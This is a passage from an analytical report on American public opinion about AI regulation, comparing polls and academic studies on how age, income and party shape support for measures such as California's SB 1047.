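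Pew's results cast doubt on the wide age gaps in the AI Policy Institute's national poll of June 2026. In that poll, the oldest voters were 32 points more likely than the youngest to be more concerned than excited. Less than two weeks later, Pew found a gap of 4 points. The AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters and used a wider age band, but these differences probably don't explain so large a discrepancy. Careless or false answers from people claiming to be young are a more likely explanation. Pew's panel has fewer such people, and Pew varies whether "more excited" or "more concerned" comes first, so people who always pick the first answer don't skew the results toward either one.

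The same problem may have affected that poll's question on mandatory safety tests, where the oldest voters were 37 points more favorable than the youngest. Annenberg's topline report has no comparable age gap on regulation. In spring 2026, 70 percent of people under 30 and 73 percent of those 65 and over said the government had done too little. In the summer, the figures were 74 and 70 percent. Each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the results are consistent with a modest difference in either direction but not with one of 37 points. Supporting a particular bill is different from wanting more regulation, but it seems unlikely to divide the generations so much more.

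In both Annenberg surveys, people aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to say the government had done too little. In the spring, 57 percent of them said so, 16 points fewer than in the oldest group. Differences in AI use explain no more than about 2 of those points. People aged 30 to 49 use AI more than older people, and heavy users were less likely than light users to want more regulation (60 percent versus 70 percent), but the difference in use between the age groups is too small to explain more. By the summer the gap had shrunk to 6 points, so the spring gap may have been partly chance.

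### Income

Pew published no income breakdown for its questions on regulation or on confidence in the government and companies. The demographic tables that the Pew Research Center (2025) released with its August 2024 results cover gender, age and race but not income, and none is about regulation. Annenberg's topline breaks down results only by party, AI use and age. UMass accounted for income when it analyzed party differences, but Eichen and colleagues do not say in their article whether income itself made a difference.

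Pew did publish income figures for what people expected from AI in February 2026. It adjusted incomes for household size and local prices, which makes the groups more comparable than the raw income bands in YouGov's SB 1047 poll. For a household of three, the lower tier was below $51,900 and the upper tier above $155,600.

| Expected effect of AI over 20 years (%) | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income | Income gap |
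|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for society | 40 | 42 | 33 | −7 |
| Positive for society | 14 | 16 | 23 | 9 |
| Negative for them personally | 32 | 32 | 24 | −8 |
| Positive for them personally | 17 | 22 | 34 | 17 |

If each tier had at least 1,000 people, the margin of error on these gaps is no more than about 5 points, so all four gaps are probably real. People with high incomes were more optimistic, especially about their own lives. People with low incomes were more often unsure, but that doesn't explain their greater pessimism. Among those with an opinion, 49 percent of the lower tier and 36 percent of the upper tier expected a negative effect on society, a wider gap than among all respondents.

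People with higher incomes are more optimistic about AI, but they also show more support for regulating it. In the YouGov poll on SB 1047, high-income voters were slightly more favorable to the bill than low-income voters, and in the 2025 Maryland survey, people with high incomes were clearly more favorable to testing and auditing AI. Education may be part of the reason, and richer people may also be more confident that rules will work as intended. Pew's published figures are not enough to test either explanation, but Pew has released the data from its August 2024 survey, which included the questions on regulation and on confidence in the government.

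## Academic studies: what predicts support, and whether party leaders shape it

Regression can separate traits that crosstabs leave mixed together, such as income and education. The analyst fits an equation such as

support = a + b₁ × age + b₂ × income + b₃ × education + b₄ × ideology

to every respondent's answers. The number b₂ is then the average difference in support between people who are one step apart in income but match on age, education and ideology. The method can't adjust for traits that nobody measured, and it doesn't show which way the influence runs.

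Experiments can test whether information changes opinions because researchers randomly assign who sees it, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. But researchers can't randomly assign age, income or party. If the information shifts Republicans' opinions more than Democrats', researchers can attribute the shift within each party to the information, but the difference between the parties could still come from age, education or anything else that varies with party.

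### Choosing between regulatory packages

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used both methods in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults for them in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. The rest were in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A computer randomly gave every proposal one of two purposes (strengthening "people's safety against AI harms" or strengthening technological innovation), one of two authors (government authorities or technology firms) and one of two levels (national or international). Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features were random, how often people chose proposals with a given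 feature shows how much it mattered to them. People picked the first proposal 56 percent of the time, but this didn't favor either purpose, because each was equally likely to come first.

| Effect on the chance of being chosen, in points | All seven countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rather than innovation | 12.5 ± 0.9 | 16.8 ± 1.5 |
| Government rather than technology firms | 2.9 ± 0.9 | 2.8 ± 1.5 |
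| International rather than national | 2.9 ± 0.8 | 0.4 ± 1.3 |

Americans cared more about safety than the average respondent did, but less than Britons and Germans. The effect was 22 points in Britain and 21 in Germany, but only 3 in India and 1 in China.

These figures understate how often people chose a safety proposal over one with a different purpose. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. A rough calculation that leaves out those pairs suggests Americans chose the safety proposal about 65 percent of the time, and people across all seven countries about 61 percent.

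The wording may have slightly favored safety, because many people think of regulation as a restraint and may have found it odd for a regulation to aim at strengthening innovation. None of the proposals mentioned testing the most advanced models, so the experiment is indirect evidence about a bill like SB 1047.

### Why the pooled results could hide an American divide

Before the experiment, respondents rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg ran a regression on the answers from all seven countries. The table shows some of the differences they found, with other traits held constant.

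| Comparison | Difference in agreement, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ages 65 and over, compared with 18 to 34 | 0.60 ± 0.15 |
| High income, compared with low | 0.62 ± 0.13 |
| High education, compared with low | 0.66 ± 0.14 |
| Sees AI as a risk, compared with an opportunity | 0.63 ± 0.15 |
| High knowledge of AI, compared with low | 0.26 ± 0.09 |
| Left-wing, compared with center | 0.09 ± 0.11 |
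| Right-wing, compared with center | −0.04 ± 0.13 |
| High trust in government, compared with low | 0.12 ± 0.15 |

Perceived risk and knowledge predicted support, while ideology and trust in government did not. The relationship between perceived risk and support was not linear, however. People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity were slightly less supportive than those who saw it as an opportunity, perhaps because many of them had given it little thought.

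This result doesn't rule out a party difference in the United States. The survey had no question about party. It measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and who should provide for people. Americans were only 14 percent of the sample, and the published regression doesn't report them separately. The pooled difference of 0.13 points between left and right could reflect a small gap in every country. It could also reflect a gap of about 0.9 points in the United States and none elsewhere, assuming every country had a similar mix of left and right. Liberals and conservatives differed over SB 1047 in the national YouGov poll, which is some reason to expect an American gap.

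The income result is more useful because, across the seven countries, income and education were each related to support when the other was held constant. That makes it less likely that the income gaps in American polls only reflect differences in education, though the pooled figures can't show whether this is true in any one country. The education estimate is also less certain than its margin of error suggests. In the United Kingdom, only 3 percent of respondents had little education, and some of them were counted more than 16 times to compensate.

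Careless answers may have inflated some of these differences. An attention check told respondents to ignore what the question seemed to ask and select only radio and TikTok, and 43 percent of the Americans failed. Random answers average 4 on this scale, so they would make a group look less supportive than it was. Lundgren and Tallberg reran the experiment without the people who failed and found nearly the same preferences, but they don't report doing the same for the regression.

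They also compared an "elite" of 1,632 people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. This resembles the pattern among richer Americans, who are more optimistic about AI but at least as supportive of regulating it.

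Part of the difference may come from where the elite lived. The high-income group made up 48 percent of the Indian sample and 35 percent of the Chinese sample, but only 13 percent of the American sample. India and China had the weakest preference for safety, and China had by far the strongest preference for government. A pooled elite with many Indian and Chinese members would therefore have a weaker preference for safety and a stronger preference for government than everyone else, even if social position made no difference within any country.

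### An older American survey

The link between age and support for regulation goes back at least to June 2018, when YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020). Eighty-two percent thought AI or robots should be carefully managed. Each respondent also rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage five problems from a list of 13 that included data privacy, biased hiring and an AI failure that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

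About 85 percent of people over 73 considered each problem very important, compared with 40 percent of those under 38. The age difference remained in a regression that included other demographic traits. People with degrees in computer science or engineering rated the problems as less important than others did. Respondents thought the catastrophic failure was among the least likely of the 13 problems to affect large numbers of people within ten years.

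*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, says that Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report on AI attitudes found Democrats more supportive of developing AI, but found no significant relationship between party and how important people thought AI governance was. Public confidence in government was already low in 2018, when 26 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41 percent for technology companies.

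An age gap of about 45 points is far too large to be chance, although people can rate a problem as important without having to choose a law to address it. Together with the seven-country regression, the gap suggests that older people have been more inclined than younger people to want AI controlled in general, even though they were less favorable to SB 1047 in YouGov's poll.

### When one party misuses AI

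During the 2024 campaign, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested whether people react differently to the same misuse of AI depending on whether their own party or the other party was responsible. They should if they judge AI policy mainly by party.

In their first experiment, in June, 1,985 Americans read about one use of AI in campaigns or read nothing. Thirty-eight percent of those who read about deceptive uses, such as fake videos of opponents, agreed that work on powerful AI should stop immediately and be banned for now, compared with 29 percent of those who read nothing. Support for stricter regulation of AI in general also rose slightly, but that increase could have been due to chance.

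A week later the researchers recruited nearly 1,500 Democrats and similar numbers of Republicans and independents. A third of each group read that Democratic candidates were making fake videos of their opponents, a third read the same text about Republican candidates, and a third read nothing. The table shows how the texts changed support for the moratorium.

| Support for a moratorium | Read nothing (%) | Read about Republican deception (change in points) | Read about Democratic deception (change in points) |
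|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 28 | +12 ± 6 | +7 ± 6 |
| Independents | 34 | +4 ± 6 | +3 ± 6 |
| Republicans | 39 | 0 ± 6 | +5 ± 6 |

Among people who read nothing, Republicans were more favorable to a moratorium than Democrats. Republicans had also been more favorable to stopping or slowing AI in AIPI's poll that May. Reading about deception by either party made Democrats more favorable to a moratorium. The changes among Republicans and independents were small enough to be due to chance.

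Supporters of each party moved about 5 points more when the other party was guilty. Neither difference is reliable alone, but their average is also about 5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 4. This is modest evidence that partisans reacted to who was responsible as well as to what they did.

News of Republican deception narrowed the gap between the parties on one question and widened it on another. It raised Democratic support for a moratorium to about 40 percent and left Republican support at 39, almost closing an 11-point gap. But when asked whether AI regulation should focus on safety or innovation, Democrats moved 0.28 points toward safety on a seven-point scale, and Republicans moved 0.27 points toward innovation. One of the paper's summary tables lists the Republican result as support for the prediction that Republicans would move toward safety, but higher numbers on that scale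 meant a stronger focus on innovation.

Neither Democrats nor Republicans rated their own party less favorably after reading that its candidates had deceived voters, although both saw AI in campaigns as a greater violation of political norms.

Jungherr and colleagues did not try to make these samples representative, and they measured opinions immediately after people read a short text. The text described candidates' actions, not their views on regulation. The experiment therefore shows how voters respond to partisan misconduct, but it is only weak evidence of what would happen if party leaders took opposite sides on a bill.

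### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Voters can adopt their party leaders' positions on AI only if those leaders have taken any. The best evidence on elected officials comes from Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

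| AI should be regulated by the government (% agreeing) | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56 | 74 | 18 |
| Democrats | 75 | 84 | 9 |
| Republicans | 43 | 68 | 25 |
| Party gap | 32 | 16 | −16 |

The overall increase was too large to be chance, but it is less certain that Republicans moved more than Democrats. Based on the percentages alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the narrowing looks real. But the researchers' regression, which used the full five-point scale, found no significant difference between the parties' changes.

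The discrepancy has two likely causes. Many Republicans may have moved only from neutral to mild agreement, which raises the percentage agreeing much more than the average score. The researchers also used a stricter threshold for significance because they were testing so many questions, which made real differences harder to detect. Each year's survey reached different officials, so some of the change could also reflect who replied.

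Most Republican officials supported regulation by 2023, when Biden was president but had not yet issued his executive order on AI, so they can't have been showing loyalty to a Republican administration. ChatGPT is an obvious explanation, although Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other events. Officials' views on particular risks and policies hardly changed.

Republican and Democratic officials disagreed much more about policies than about dangers, and the gaps were largest on policies that were already partisan disputes. After adjustment for age, gender, education, race and the kind of place officials represented, Republicans scored about 1.7 points lower than Democrats on support for universal basic income, on a five-point scale, and 1.3 points lower on raising corporate taxes. The gap was about 0.6 points on rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. There was no significant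 difference on stricter data privacy rules, which 80 percent of officials supported.

### Four things that make AI partisan

Jacobson and colleagues used a survey of state legislators and four cases of AI legislation to examine four possible triggers of partisanship that could explain this pattern.

One trigger is how a bill's supporters define the problem. In 2019 an Idaho Republican proposed a law on the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and met resistance. They then dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias and argued that the public should be able to see how it worked. The Republican-controlled legislature passed the bill unanimously.

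The choice of policy tool matters too. A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews, and both parties supported it. A 2021 amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, and a small group of Republicans voted against it even though it carried no penalties.

Who speaks for and against a bill can also affect whether the parties divide over it. In Colorado in 2021, insurers and business groups opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, the police and other users of the technology were divided over it, and some Republicans voted for it.

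The last trigger is the policy area a bill becomes attached to. The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so the debate over it focused less on crime. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a favorable policy area "subsystem shopping".

Their survey fits this account but is small. They wrote to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices replied, none of them in California. Sixty-five percent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, a gap of 29 points with a margin of error of about 17 points. All four cases were bills that became law, so they cannot show how often partisanship killed a bill.

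SB 1047 was a mixed case by these standards. Catastrophic misuse of AI was a new problem that wasn't associated with either party, which should have helped. But the bill relied on penalties and, for most of its history, a new regulator, and much of the technology industry opposed it. In the July poll of California voters, the party gap was widest on the regulator, which is consistent with that reading.

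### Whether voters will follow their leaders

Voters may become more divided over AI legislation because most of them know little about it, and people who have no view of a bill can adopt the view of a politician they trust. Hatz and colleagues warn that this could happen because officials of the two parties already favor different policies, despite having similar fears about AI.

Jacobson and colleagues add that early agreement may have been shallow. Republicans may have accepted disclosure rules to head off tougher ones, and Democrats may have accepted them as a first step. That agreement could collapse as AI companies lobby more effectively and legislators propose stricter measures. Voters already respond to who is in charge, most clearly when Republican and Democratic voters switched places on trusting the government to regulate AI.

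The opposing argument is that party leaders have not given voters a consistent signal. Democrats fought each other over SB 1047, and the party gap nearly disappeared when pollsters named supporters and critics who did not divide along party lines. Republican voters did get a signal from the White House, which opposed regulation, but most still favored government tests and audits in 2025.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that support for regulation depends on how risky AI seems, which is a further reason to doubt that the divide will grow. They compare AI with nuclear power, where accidents changed opinion. A serious AI accident could frighten people in both parties at once, much as the arrival of ChatGPT seems to have shifted the views of local officials in both. However, their evidence that risk matters more than ideology comes from pooled data, and people who already want regulation may describe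 AI as risky to justify it. Jungherr and colleagues' results also suggest that the reaction to an accident could depend on whom people blamed.

The evidence for a growing divide between the parties is strongest on questions about leaders and institutions, such as whom to trust or whether to keep a president's executive order. It is weaker on whether companies should have to test their models, where the parties have moved closer since 2024. Leaders could still divide the parties on testing by making one bill a party cause. None of these studies measured how much, which would require describing the same bill to everyone and randomly varying which party's leaders were said to support it. AIPI came closest in July 2024, when it asked the same Californians about legislators' votes on SB 1047 and then about Newsom's signature.
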